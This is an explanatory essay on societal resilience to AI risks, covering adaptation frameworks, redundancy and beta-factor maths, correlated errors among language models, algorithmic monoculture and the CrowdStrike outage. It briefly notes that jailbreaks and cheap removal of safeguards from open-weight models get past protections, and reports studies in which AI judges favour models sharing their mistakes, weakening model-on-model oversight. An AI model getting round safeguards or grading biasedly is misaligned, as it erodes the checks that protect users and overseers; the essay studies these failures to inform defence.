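# Societal resilience to AI-related risks: redundancy, crisis exercises and AI for defence

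## What does it mean for a society to be resilient to AI?

Societal resilience to AI is the ability of a society's systems, such as hospitals, power grids, banks and elections, to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms that AI causes or worsens. Some of those harms come from people who deliberately misuse AI for fraud, fabricated video, cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. Others come from malfunctions, or from organisations that rely so heavily on an AI system that its failure stops their work. Most resilience measures work outside the AI model. For example, a bank can become more resilient to AI-written fraud by training its staff to recognise forged emails.

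Engineers and disaster planners were assessing how well infrastructure and communities withstand shocks long before the idea of resilience was applied to AI, as Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) recount in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, a proposal for measuring a country's preparedness for AI-related risks. Climate policy is a close parallel. Governments cut emissions to limit warming and build flood defences to cope with the warming that happens anyway. Efforts to manage the most capable AI systems have concentrated on what developers build and release, which is the equivalent of cutting emissions. Some institutions now work on the equivalent of flood defences. The UK government's AI Security Institute has a Societal Resilience team, and the institute's *Navigating the uncharted* lists its first four priorities: overreliance on AI in critical systems, emotional dependence on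 chatbots, fraud and other crime, and instability in financial markets.

The four-part definition of resilience (resist, absorb, recover, adapt) comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts. Other writers use the word more narrowly, for a society's capacity to keep adjusting to new risks. The broader definition includes that capacity and also covers ordinary precautions such as a spare generator.

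### The causal chain from capability to harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from an AI capability to a damaged society into five steps. During development, someone builds a system with a certain capability. During diffusion, the system becomes available to users. During use, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, deliberately or by accident. The initial harm is the first damaging event that results. The impact is the harm that follows from that event, which one might measure in lives, money or lost national security.

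The running example is spear phishing, which means sending fraudulent messages tailored to particular recipients. A criminal uses a general-purpose AI model to automate such emails and sends them to an arms manufacturer's staff. The initial harm occurs if an email works and the criminal gets into the company's files. The impact comes later, when the criminal sells stolen weapon designs to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die as a result.

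Measures that act on the first two steps are called capability-modifying interventions. They change which AI capabilities developers build or who can use them. A developer can train its model to refuse requests for phishing emails, release the model to a small group before the public, or close the accounts of customers who break its terms. Adaptation acts on the later steps. It changes society to reduce harm from AI, taking as given which capabilities exist and who has them. This assumption is realistic for the arms manufacturer, which has no say over which models criminals can get.

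Bernardi and colleagues sort adaptation by the step that it precedes:

- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly. The manufacturer can make its employees' names and contact details difficult to find. A government can make a credible threat of punishment, which belongs here because its value lies in deterring the attempt, even though the penalty itself comes afterwards.
- Defence accepts that the emails go out and reduces the chance that they succeed. The company can train its staff, install tools that warn of suspected phishing, and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, each with a colleague's approval.
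- Remedy accepts that the criminal has got in and limits what follows. The company can keep false and misleading documents on its servers. The government can discourage employees with unwritten know-how from working for the foreign buyer, since documents alone are often not enough.

The remedy is different for an ordinary victim. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language companion to the paper, gives the example of phishing emails used in a financial scam, where better spam filters are a defence and insurance or a compensation scheme is the remedy.

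The boundaries between the three depend on which event one picks as the initial harm. Restricting access to files is a defence if the initial harm is the theft of files, but a remedy if it is the theft of an employee's password. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that the same case can fit the chain in several equally valid ways, and they offer the scheme as an aid to thinking up measures. They don't claim that the measures in their examples would work.

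### Resist, absorb, recover, adapt

Bengio and colleagues group measures by when they act in relation to a shock. Resistance reduces the likelihood or severity of the shock before it occurs. Absorption keeps critical functions going during the shock, and recovery restores normal working afterwards. Adaptation changes systems to make them less vulnerable to the next shock.

A hospital can resist ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays, by requiring a second proof of identity besides the password and regularly checking its software for weaknesses. If attackers get in anyway, the hospital can absorb the attack if its network is divided into segments, so that automatic shutdown isolates the infected machines while backup infrastructure carries the critical work. It can then recover without paying by rebuilding its systems from copies kept offline, out of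 the attackers' reach. Adaptation happens largely beyond the hospital, through a body that collects incident reports and feeds back the lessons, and through incentives for everyone to secure their systems better.

The two schemes line up roughly as follows.

| Point in the causal chain | Kind of measure, after Bernardi and colleagues | Spear-phishing example | Nearest function, after Bengio and colleagues |
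|---|---|---|---|
| Development and diffusion | Capability-modifying | Train the model to refuse; limit who can use it | Mostly outside the scheme |
| Before use | Avoidance | Hide staff contact details; threaten punishment | Resist |
| Between use and initial harm | Defence | Staff training, warning tools, restricted files | Resist, sometimes absorb |
| Between initial harm and impact | Remedy | False documents, compensation | Absorb and recover |
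| Between one episode and the next | Repeated cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses and measuring results | Report the attack and revise the training | Adapt |

The categories do not always match. Bernardi and colleagues count human review of high-stakes AI decisions as a defence, whereas Bengio and colleagues list it under absorption, as a way to keep functions running when an AI system fails. The international report also counts independent audits before deployment as resistance, but an audit that delays a release affects who has the capability and when, so it is partly a capability-modifying measure.

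The word "adapt" is more confusing because it has a wide sense and a narrow one. In the wide sense, adaptation is every measure downstream of diffusion, including spam filters and spare generators. In the narrow sense, it covers only lasting change after a shock or in expectation of one. Gandhi and colleagues distinguish the two by using "coping capacity" for the immediate response and "adaptive capacity" for the medium and long term. They also note that the two can conflict, because coping preserves a system as it was, while adaptation may require giving up parts of it. For example, a hospital that restored its old network perfectly within a day would have recovered very well but would still be open to the same attack.

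Defending computers against attack largely means finding vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can use, and writing patches, which fix them. A deepfake is AI-generated or AI-altered audio, image or video showing something that nobody said or that did not happen. One protection against deepfakes is provenance, a verifiable record of where a piece of media came from and how it was edited. Another is prebunking, which means warning people about a false claim or manipulation technique before they encounter it.

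Absorbing a shock usually depends on redundancy, which means having more than one way to perform a function, so that one failure does not stop it. A hospital with both mains power and a generator has redundant power. Redundancy does not protect against a common-cause failure, in which one event or flaw disables several supposedly separate systems at once. A flood could do this if the generator stood in the same basement as the mains equipment. The equivalent problem in AI is algorithmic monoculture, in which many organisations rely on the same or closely similar models, so their errors coincide. Short of a full second system, an organisation can keep a fallback, a simpler or manual way of working, such as paper records, for when the main system is unavailable. Officials can rehearse their response to such failures in a tabletop exercise, a facilitated discussion in which they work through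 an imaginary crisis as it unfolds.

### What a risk consists of

The simplest way to break down a risk is into the probability of a bad event and the severity of its consequences. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, use a finer decomposition from safety engineering:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability ÷ Ability to cope

A hazard is a source of danger, and its value in the formula reflects how severe and how common it is. Exposure is how much people, property or systems come into contact with the hazard. Vulnerability is how easily the hazard damages them on contact, which is broader than a flaw in software. Ability to cope covers dealing with the accident and recovering from it. A company worried about a supplier leaking its data can choose a more trustworthy supplier (less hazard), keep the supplier out of rooms that hold sensitive data (less exposure),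 or encrypt the data so that a leak reveals nothing (less vulnerability).

In the phishing case, the hazard is the stream of convincing emails. Exposure depends on how many employees an outsider can reach, and vulnerability on how readily those employees give up their passwords. The ability to cope depends on what the company does once the criminal is inside. Capability-modifying interventions reduce the hazard. Avoidance reduces the hazard or the exposure, defence mostly reduces vulnerability, and remedy improves the ability to cope. In formal terms, the case for adaptation is mostly that organisations that cannot change the hazard can still work on the other three terms.

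The formula is notional. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that the multiplication sign only indicates that the factors interact, so nobody should put numbers in and expect a meaningful total. The factors can also worsen together. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) starts from the premise that companies increase society's vulnerability when they deploy AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The formula also divides by the ability to cope, which may be zero in a loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. If it is zero, the risk has no upper bound.

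Hendrycks and Mazeika also assign each branch of AI safety research to parts of the formula. Alignment research tries to give AI systems acceptable goals, which makes the systems themselves less hazardous. Systemic safety reduces hazards in the setting where people use AI, including by applying AI to cyber defence and institutional decisions. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) compares systemic safety to drying a wet floor with a fan rather than putting up a sign.

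### Three arguments for adaptation

Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons that work on the models will not be enough. The first is that capabilities spread as costs fall. Training GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price, and by 2024 some 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. To control everyone who could reach a given level of capability, a regulator would have to watch more and more people, eventually including private individuals.

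These figures concern a fixed level of capability, not the frontier. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, according to Bengio and colleagues, so few organisations can build one. Bernardi and colleagues accept that rules aimed at whoever is currently ahead may remain feasible. But other developers catch up, and those who release open-weight models cannot withdraw them, because anyone can download the trained parameters. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. If that gap is representative, restricting a frontier model delays the spread of its abilities by months.

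A delay of months can still be valuable. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* argues for making the most of "adaptation buffers". The podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* describes these as the windows between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability, during which society can prepare. On this view, restriction and adaptation are stages of one plan, and a delay is mostly wasted if nobody uses it to prepare. Bernardi and colleagues seem to agree, since they recommend staged release, a capability-modifying measure, to give society time to adapt.

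The second argument is that safeguards fail. Some developers release models without them. People who have a model's parameters can remove its safeguards cheaply, and other users can often get around them with carefully worded requests, known as jailbreaking. Models may also leak, as Meta's Llama did a week after the company began offering it to researchers on request. Later evidence mostly supports this argument. Bengio and colleagues report that attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they used to but still at a relatively high rate. The argument is even stronger for open-weight models, because a developer that discovers a problem cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

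Some evidence is more favourable to safeguards. Removing harmful material from the training data protects a model against later tampering about ten times as well as defences that developers add after training, though it can also weaken some useful abilities. As of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a closed model's parameters. Safeguards should not stand alone, but they are still worth improving, because one that fails against experts may still stop most of the people who try to get past it.

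Third, restrictions block good uses along with bad ones. A developer that removes a model's knowledge of virology may hinder a would-be bioterrorist, but will also hinder students and scientists who work on disease. Similarly, a model that finds software vulnerabilities can help an attacker exploit them or a defender patch them. The relative advantage that a technology gives to attackers and defenders is called the offence-defence balance. Adaptation can avoid blocking some good uses because it acts where the context is visible. A laboratory supplier can check who is ordering a dangerous genetic sequence, but a chatbot usually cannot check who is asking an anonymous question.

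This seems the weakest of the three as a general claim. Capability-modifying measures need not be blunt, since a developer can give vetted virologists access that it denies to the public. Adaptation can also be intrusive. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that social media platforms might require proof that an account holder is human, and that governments might criminalise election interference, subject to free speech. Both would burden people who have done nothing wrong. The measures have to be compared case by case, on how much legitimate activity each obstructs relative to the risk it removes.

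The three arguments show that the alternative to adaptation is incomplete, but not that adaptation works. There is little direct evidence on how effective most resilience measures are against AI risks, so advocates cite precedents instead. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* cites road deaths, which began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks to seat belts, crumple zones, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving. The precedent is encouraging, but it supports a mixture of measures, because seat belts and crumple zones are changes to the car, and the nearest equivalent in AI is a change to the model. Societies also adapted far more slowly than AI capabilities are advancing. Motor vehicles had been spreading for much of a century before the deaths fell, and Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act on smoking after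 its harms were widely understood.

### Complement or centrepiece

Most of these writers treat resilience as a complement to safeguards. Bengio and colleagues call it a form of defence in depth, which means layering independent protections so that others remain when one fails. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor instead make resilience the overall approach to policy. They regard AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, comparable to electricity, whose effects depend on how institutions adopt it.

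Their case for resilience starts from uncertainty about the risks. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but AI catastrophes have no comparable record and no precise model, so forecasters' probabilities differ by orders of magnitude. Policies that depend on assessing risks in advance therefore have little evidence behind them. Liability, which makes those responsible pay afterwards, is hard to apply when the cause of a harm is in doubt, and it may deter useful development. Resilience requires less foresight. Institutions act beforehand to limit the damage from shocks that they cannot predict in detail. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up, adds that this applies to diffuse harms as well as catastrophes.

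Narayanan and Kapoor go further than other advocates of resilience in opposing "nonproliferation", by which they mean policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as licences, export controls and bans on open-weight models. They consider these policies unenforceable, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and harmful, because they leave society dependent on a few suppliers. If most applications run on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A related essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, observes that controlling nuclear weapons took an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was partly enforceable only because the weapons need enriched uranium. The closest equivalent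 in AI is probably the computing hardware for frontier training, but falling costs are weakening that bottleneck.

The argument about single points of failure is persuasive against policies that would leave two or three companies supplying everyone, but much less so against narrower measures. Narayanan and Kapoor also class removing dangerous knowledge from a model as nonproliferation, and they hold that nonproliferation measures, with limited exceptions, reduce resilience in the long run, partly by drawing attention away from defences further downstream. That need not happen, because a government can pay for hospital generators in the same year that it requires developers to filter their training data.

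They also say in the follow-up that risks arise when organisations deploy AI, not when developers build it, so there are many points at which to intervene. This holds for fraud and faulty medical software, but not for an AI system that does damage while its developer is still testing it, when the institutions that are supposed to adapt may not know it exists.

How far a society can rely on resilience therefore depends partly on how AI develops. The AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes AI systems automating AI research, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that self-improving systems would soon invalidate any estimate of what AI cannot do. Yet the two camps agreed on much near-term policy in a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), including independent audits and more technical expertise in government. They also agreed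 that defenders might build resilience by using AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups and acknowledge that disagreement remains over one. They expect the other three to help however AI develops: protecting institutions such as the free press, building technical and administrative capacity, and making direct preparations such as early warning systems. The fourth group includes open model releases, wide access to AI for defence, and competition among regulators. These policies would help if AI remains a normal technology, but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise pursuing these policies cautiously for now and being ready to change course.

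## How much protection does a second system give?

The most direct way to absorb the failure of an AI system is to have another one ready. How much the second system helps depends on how often both fail on the same case. Suppose a hospital uses AI to pick out urgent scans, and the system fails in 1% of cases. The hospital adds a second system with the same failure rate. If the two fail independently, meaning that a failure of one doesn't make a failure of the other more likely, both fail in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of cases, or one in ten thousand. With a third independent system that has the same failure rate, all three would fail in one case in a million.

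The chance that both systems fail is the first system's failure rate multiplied by the chance that the second fails when the first has already failed. If each system fails in 1% of cases and their failures are independent, the second still has a 1% chance of failing after the first has failed. If that chance is 50% instead, both systems fail in 0.5% of cases, and the second system only halves the risk.

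### Failures with a common cause

The nuclear industry has led the work on common cause failures. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* traces the first guideline on modelling them to a US reactor safety study of 1975. The simplest method is the beta-factor model. According to Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, it became the de facto choice for safety systems because the international standard IEC 61508 includes it.

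The model splits each system's failures into two kinds. A share b comes from causes that disable both systems at once, such as a power cut. The remaining share, 1 − b, comes from causes private to each system. If each system fails with probability p, then:

Chance that both fail = bp + ((1 − b)p)²

The first term is the chance of a common-cause failure, and the second is the chance that two private failures coincide. With p at 1% and b at 10%, the first term is 0.1% and the second is 0.0081%, for a total of about 0.108%. That is nearly eleven times the figure for independent systems, even though nine in ten of each system's failures are private. For three systems, the second term becomes a cube instead of a square.

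| Share of failures with a common cause (b) | Both of two systems fail | All of three systems fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.010% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.020% | 0.010% |
| 5% | 0.059% | 0.050% |
| 10% | 0.108% | 0.100% |
| 50% | 0.503% | 0.500% |

When the common share is 10%, a third system lowers the risk from 0.108% to 0.100%, and adding more systems cannot bring it below 0.1%. Halving the common share to 5% lowers the risk with two systems to 0.059%. So an organisation with two systems usually gains more by making them less alike than by buying a third. The lecture notes *Common Cause (i.e., Dependent) Failures* state more generally that extra components bring little benefit when the common cause is much more likely than several private failures at once.

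The model assumes that a common cause disables every component, according to *Beta Factor Model*, a guide from the software maker PTC. In practice, a heatwave might shut down only two of three servers, so the model can understate how much protection a third system adds.

The formula also assumes that one working system is enough and that somebody switches to it in time. If the changeover fails once in ten attempts, that alone leaves the hospital with a 0.1% risk. Switching in time is harder with AI because a model can give a wrong answer without any sign of a fault. If two systems disagree, the organisation knows that at least one is wrong, but not which. It then needs either a safe default or a third system for a majority vote. Voting gives less protection than a backup whose failures are obvious, because two wrong systems can outvote a correct one. Three independent systems that each err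 1% of the time produce a wrong majority in up to 0.03% of cases.

### Separately written programs

Duplicating hardware works well against wear, because two pumps rarely wear out at the same moment, but every copy has the same design faults from the start. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that the success of redundant hardware therefore does not carry over automatically to software. One proposed remedy was N-version programming, in which separate teams write their own versions of the same program and a computer takes the majority output. Its promised reliability depended on the teams making different mistakes.

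Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests and then ran on a million more.

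Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, there would have been about 126 such cases.

Shared teaching does not seem to explain this, because the common faults the researchers first examined all involved programs from both universities. Most were subtle errors of geometry or numerical analysis. For example, at least two programmers handled only one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are simply harder, so people who work separately go wrong in the same places. They also warn that the programs were short and that the result might not extend to other applications. They concluded that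 voting may give less protection than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used the same specification and the same number of tests, and 48 AI-written programs passed the entry test. Those programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if their failures had been independent. The most common mistake was again geometrical. Many programs computed the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle enclosing them, which the specification called for.

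Majority voting still helped. The average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence to date that the technique is useful with AI. But one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounted for more than half of all the failures, and in a group of three the other two could outvote it. Voting gave hardly any protection against the mistake that many programs shared, and at the 95th percentile the count fell only from 429 to 419.

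A broader test had similar results. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models, many of them small or older, write solutions to 224 programming problems. Single solutions that had passed a basic check were fully correct 88% of the time. Voting among three raised this to 90%, and voting among five to 91%. These gains were 43% and 44% of what they would have been if the solutions had failed independently. When all the solutions came from one model, the gains were 27% of that ideal for three solutions and 24% for five. Varying a model's prompt made almost no difference. Failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs than on ordinary ones, so a backup may help less in unusual conditions.

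### Do different language models make different mistakes?

Organisations that buy from two AI companies presumably hope that the second model will catch the first one's errors. The largest study of this, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Hugging Face's leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For the third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

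For each pair of models on the leaderboards, the researchers took the questions that both models got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. The average was 60% on Helm, where random choice among the wrong answers would have given 33%, and 42% on Hugging Face, where it would have given 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for shared companies and architectures. Some pairs agreed almost completely for no known reason, including a model from Google and one from the company Writer, which gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

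These percentages are not values of b, because they do not measure how often both models err. They matter most to an organisation that treats agreement between two models as a sign that the answer is right. Random choice is also a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that better models may converge on the wrong answers closest to the truth.

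Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance alone, so raw agreement makes good models look more alike than they are. Their measure, CAPA, is:

CAPA = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

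A similarity score of zero means that the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and one means complete agreement. The calculation uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly favour different answers still count as similar. The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. The more capable models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend.

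The researchers also tested models as judges of other models' answers, a common way to check AI output. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjustment for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a more accurate Llama model 67% correct. An organisation that uses one model to check another may therefore miss the errors the two share.

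Both studies used models that are now old, but the pattern has persisted. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, on choosing the better of two responses. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. For two equally reliable systems, this correlation is close to b in the beta-factor model. The models erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. At 92% accuracy, both models in a pair are therefore wrong on about 5% of items instead of 0.6%, so when one errs, the other also errs about 60% of the time.

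Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an effective number of judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation r:

Effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

The three frontier models were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models, with a correlation (r) of 0.21, were equivalent to 3.5. Adding judges of the same kind soon adds little, because the equivalent number of independent judges approaches 1 ÷ r as the number of judges grows. At the frontier models' correlation, that limit is about 1.8. The same ceiling appears in the beta-factor table.

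AI models also tend to make similar errors in numerical estimates. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, while earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough estimates of quantities. On one set of questions, averaging all 15 models' estimates did not reduce their bias, although it would have cut it almost fourfold if their errors had been independent.

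Errors in the answer key could create part of this effect, since every good model would then appear to fail on the same items. This is a particular concern for models that are right more than nine times in ten. In the study of small models, an audit flagged 5.5% of the items as possibly mislabelled, but removing them changed the shared error only slightly. Similar training data is an obvious candidate for the cause of the similarity, but none of these studies isolates its effect. Two leading models seem far from independent on tests of this kind, but it is much less certain how far this holds for open-ended work.

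### When everyone relies on one algorithm

A second model protects one organisation, but algorithmic monoculture is a problem for society as a whole. The usual worry is a sudden shock, such as an attack on a flaw in a model that many organisations share. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing a model can do harm even without such a shock.

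In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Nobody can observe the candidates' true value. Each firm ranks them either with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Total welfare is the combined value of the two people hired.

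If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second-ranked candidate. Its own evaluator would have judged the candidates independently, and might have picked out a good one whom the algorithm underrated. A firm therefore benefits from independence, and gives it up only if the algorithm is sufficiently more accurate than its own evaluator.

The proof starts from the level of accuracy at which a firm whose rival uses the algorithm would do equally well with the algorithm or a human evaluator. A firm using a human evaluator does better if its rival also uses one, because a less accurate rival more often leaves the best candidate available. Both firms would therefore do better if both used human evaluators than if both used the algorithm. If the algorithm becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm will prefer it whatever the other does, but both will still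 be worse off than if both used human evaluators. The result resembles Braess's paradox in traffic, in which a new road can slow every driver down.

The theorem requires two conditions:

- When two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice in either ranking is still better on average than the second choice in the same ranking.
- The firm that hires second does better when the firm that hires first has a less accurate ranking.

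Both conditions always hold in the standard Mallows model, where a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. They also hold for three candidates when the errors follow a bell curve. In Plackett–Luce, another standard model, sharing makes no difference. In one case with 15 candidates, firms do better by sharing. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the humans, welfare rises even though everyone uses it.

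The losses also look modest. In one example with three candidates, Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate a loss of about 4%. In another, with three firms, each firm's average result falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. They can construct worse cases, including some in which welfare is negative, but these depend on candidates who cost more than they produce. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there.

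Kim and colleagues tested such predictions in simulated job markets with real résumés. As predicted, firms that ranked applicants with AI hired the least suitable people when they all used the same model. However, firms did best when they used the latest models from different companies. These models were more correlated than a random selection of models, but their greater accuracy more than made up for it.

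The effects on applicants were mixed. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each firm had picked its interviewees independently at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of the applicants whom every firm rejected may have been unsuitable. When the simulation let firms make further offers until they had filled their posts, the applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better under monoculture, because favoured applicants had several offers to choose from.

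For resilience, the everyday harm from monoculture is probably a smaller concern than the main danger of a shared system, which is that it fails for everyone on the same day. These models of hiring don't include a sudden shock of that kind.

### Can a backup make a system less safe?

So far, a poorly chosen backup has merely added little. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) argues that redundancy can do positive harm. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. Sagan gave three reasons why more guards might produce less security:

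- Common-mode error: an addition can create a new way for the whole system to fail. An extra guard might be the insider who helps the thieves.
- Social shirking: people take less care when they expect somebody else to catch the problem.
- Overcompensation: people who feel better protected take greater risks.

Each of these problems has a plausible equivalent in AI. Two systems need software to compare them or switch between them, and that software can fail or be attacked. Knight and Leveson also argue that extra components can make the whole system less reliable. A radiologist may look less closely at a scan that an AI system will also read. A hospital with a backup may hand more decisions to its main system than it would without one.

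Sagan accepts that his argument does not show that extra guards are useless, only that how many to use needs careful thought. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a generic security force. The results supported two of the three hypotheses, including common-mode error. A simulation can show that a mechanism is coherent, but not how strong it is at a real facility.

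The beta-factor formula gives a rough idea of how much shirking or overconfidence would cancel the benefit of a second system. If one system fails 1% of the time and a second is added with a common share of 10%, carelessness would have to raise each system's failure rate more than sixfold, to about 6.5%, before the pair was as unreliable as the original system alone. With a common share of 56%, close to the correlation among the frontier models, a rise to about 1.8% would be enough. Sagan's objection is therefore strongest against backups that closely resemble the main system, because they offer little protection to offset the false confidence they create.

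### What makes an alternative different in fact

Ecologists distinguish functional diversity, where components do different things, from response diversity, where components do the same job but react differently to a disturbance. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, apply the distinction to AI and argue that a backup needs response diversity. Two systems with different brand names can still react to a disturbance in the same way.

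Using a second model from a different company does little to ensure that the two systems make different errors. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, frontier models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for different versions of Google's Gemini. The correlation between a frontier model and a small open-weight model was only 0.07, but the small models are much less accurate. On one set of questions, a majority vote of six frontier and five open-weight models was right 91.5% of the time, while the three best frontier models alone reached 93.3%. On another set, about the safety of responses, the mixed group did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

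Buyers could also measure similarity directly. Tieman and Markou compressed the outputs of 38 models in pairs, since texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together. The pairs that differed most on this measure had about half the excess of shared wrong answers of the pairs that differed least. Differences in the meaning of the outputs showed no such relationship. The link is a statistical tendency across many pairs, so it is better suited to shortlisting models than to certifying that two are independent.

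Two models that learned from similar text may share its errors, and two systems given the same ambiguous instructions may misread them in the same way. Some of the shared faults in the AI-written launch programs came from an ambiguity in the specification. Varying the form of the task can help a little. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models translated programming tasks into formal specifications, either twice in one language or once in each of two deliberately different languages. Using two languages lowered the rate at which both versions contained the same error from 10.1% to 5.7% on one benchmark and from 25.2% to 21.9% on another.

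**Cloud and power.** Shared infrastructure matters more for outages than for wrong answers, and the two problems need different remedies. A second model with the same blind spots still helps when the first company's service goes down, if it runs somewhere else. Many AI companies rent computing from the same few cloud providers, so models from two companies may run in the same data centre. If a fifth of a system's failures come from its cloud provider and the backup uses the same facilities, b is at least 20%. Both systems then fail together at least 0.2% of the time, twenty times the figure for independent systems, however different the models are. The same reasoning applies to a shared electricity supply, network connection or login service. An organisation therefore has to find out what each system depends on, which its suppliers may be reluctant to disclose.

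If one technician maintains both systems, a single mistake or absence can affect both. But involving people may also make shared errors less likely, since human forecasters' errors are much less correlated with one another than those of language models. To keep that advantage, a human reviewer has to reach a judgement before seeing the model's answer. A manual fallback also requires people who have practised the work recently enough to do it without the model.

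## What keeps essential services running when AI or computing fails?

The large computing outages since 2024 show fairly well which fallbacks work. Most began in ordinary software, not in an AI model, but AI services depend on the same kinds of update, login and network systems as other software.

### Three outages

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike crashed customers' Windows computers with a faulty update to Falcon, a program that watches for signs of attack. This was not an AI failure. The update was a file describing suspicious behaviour to look for, and The Hacker News (2024) traces the crash to the file requiring 21 inputs when Falcon supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing input, it read outside the memory it was supposed to use. Because Falcon runs in the innermost layer of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike had a tool for checking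 such files, but a flaw in the tool let this one through, as TechTarget explains.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Television stations went off the air, hospitals cancelled appointments and air travellers faced disruption, according to The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*. Macs, Linux machines and Windows computers that had not downloaded the file kept working.

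Recovery took much longer than issuing the correction. Machines that crashed every time they started could not download the new file, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that just over 97% of machines were back online after five days and about 99% after ten. Because of the common-cause problem, a spare computer would not have helped a hospital if the spare also ran Falcon.

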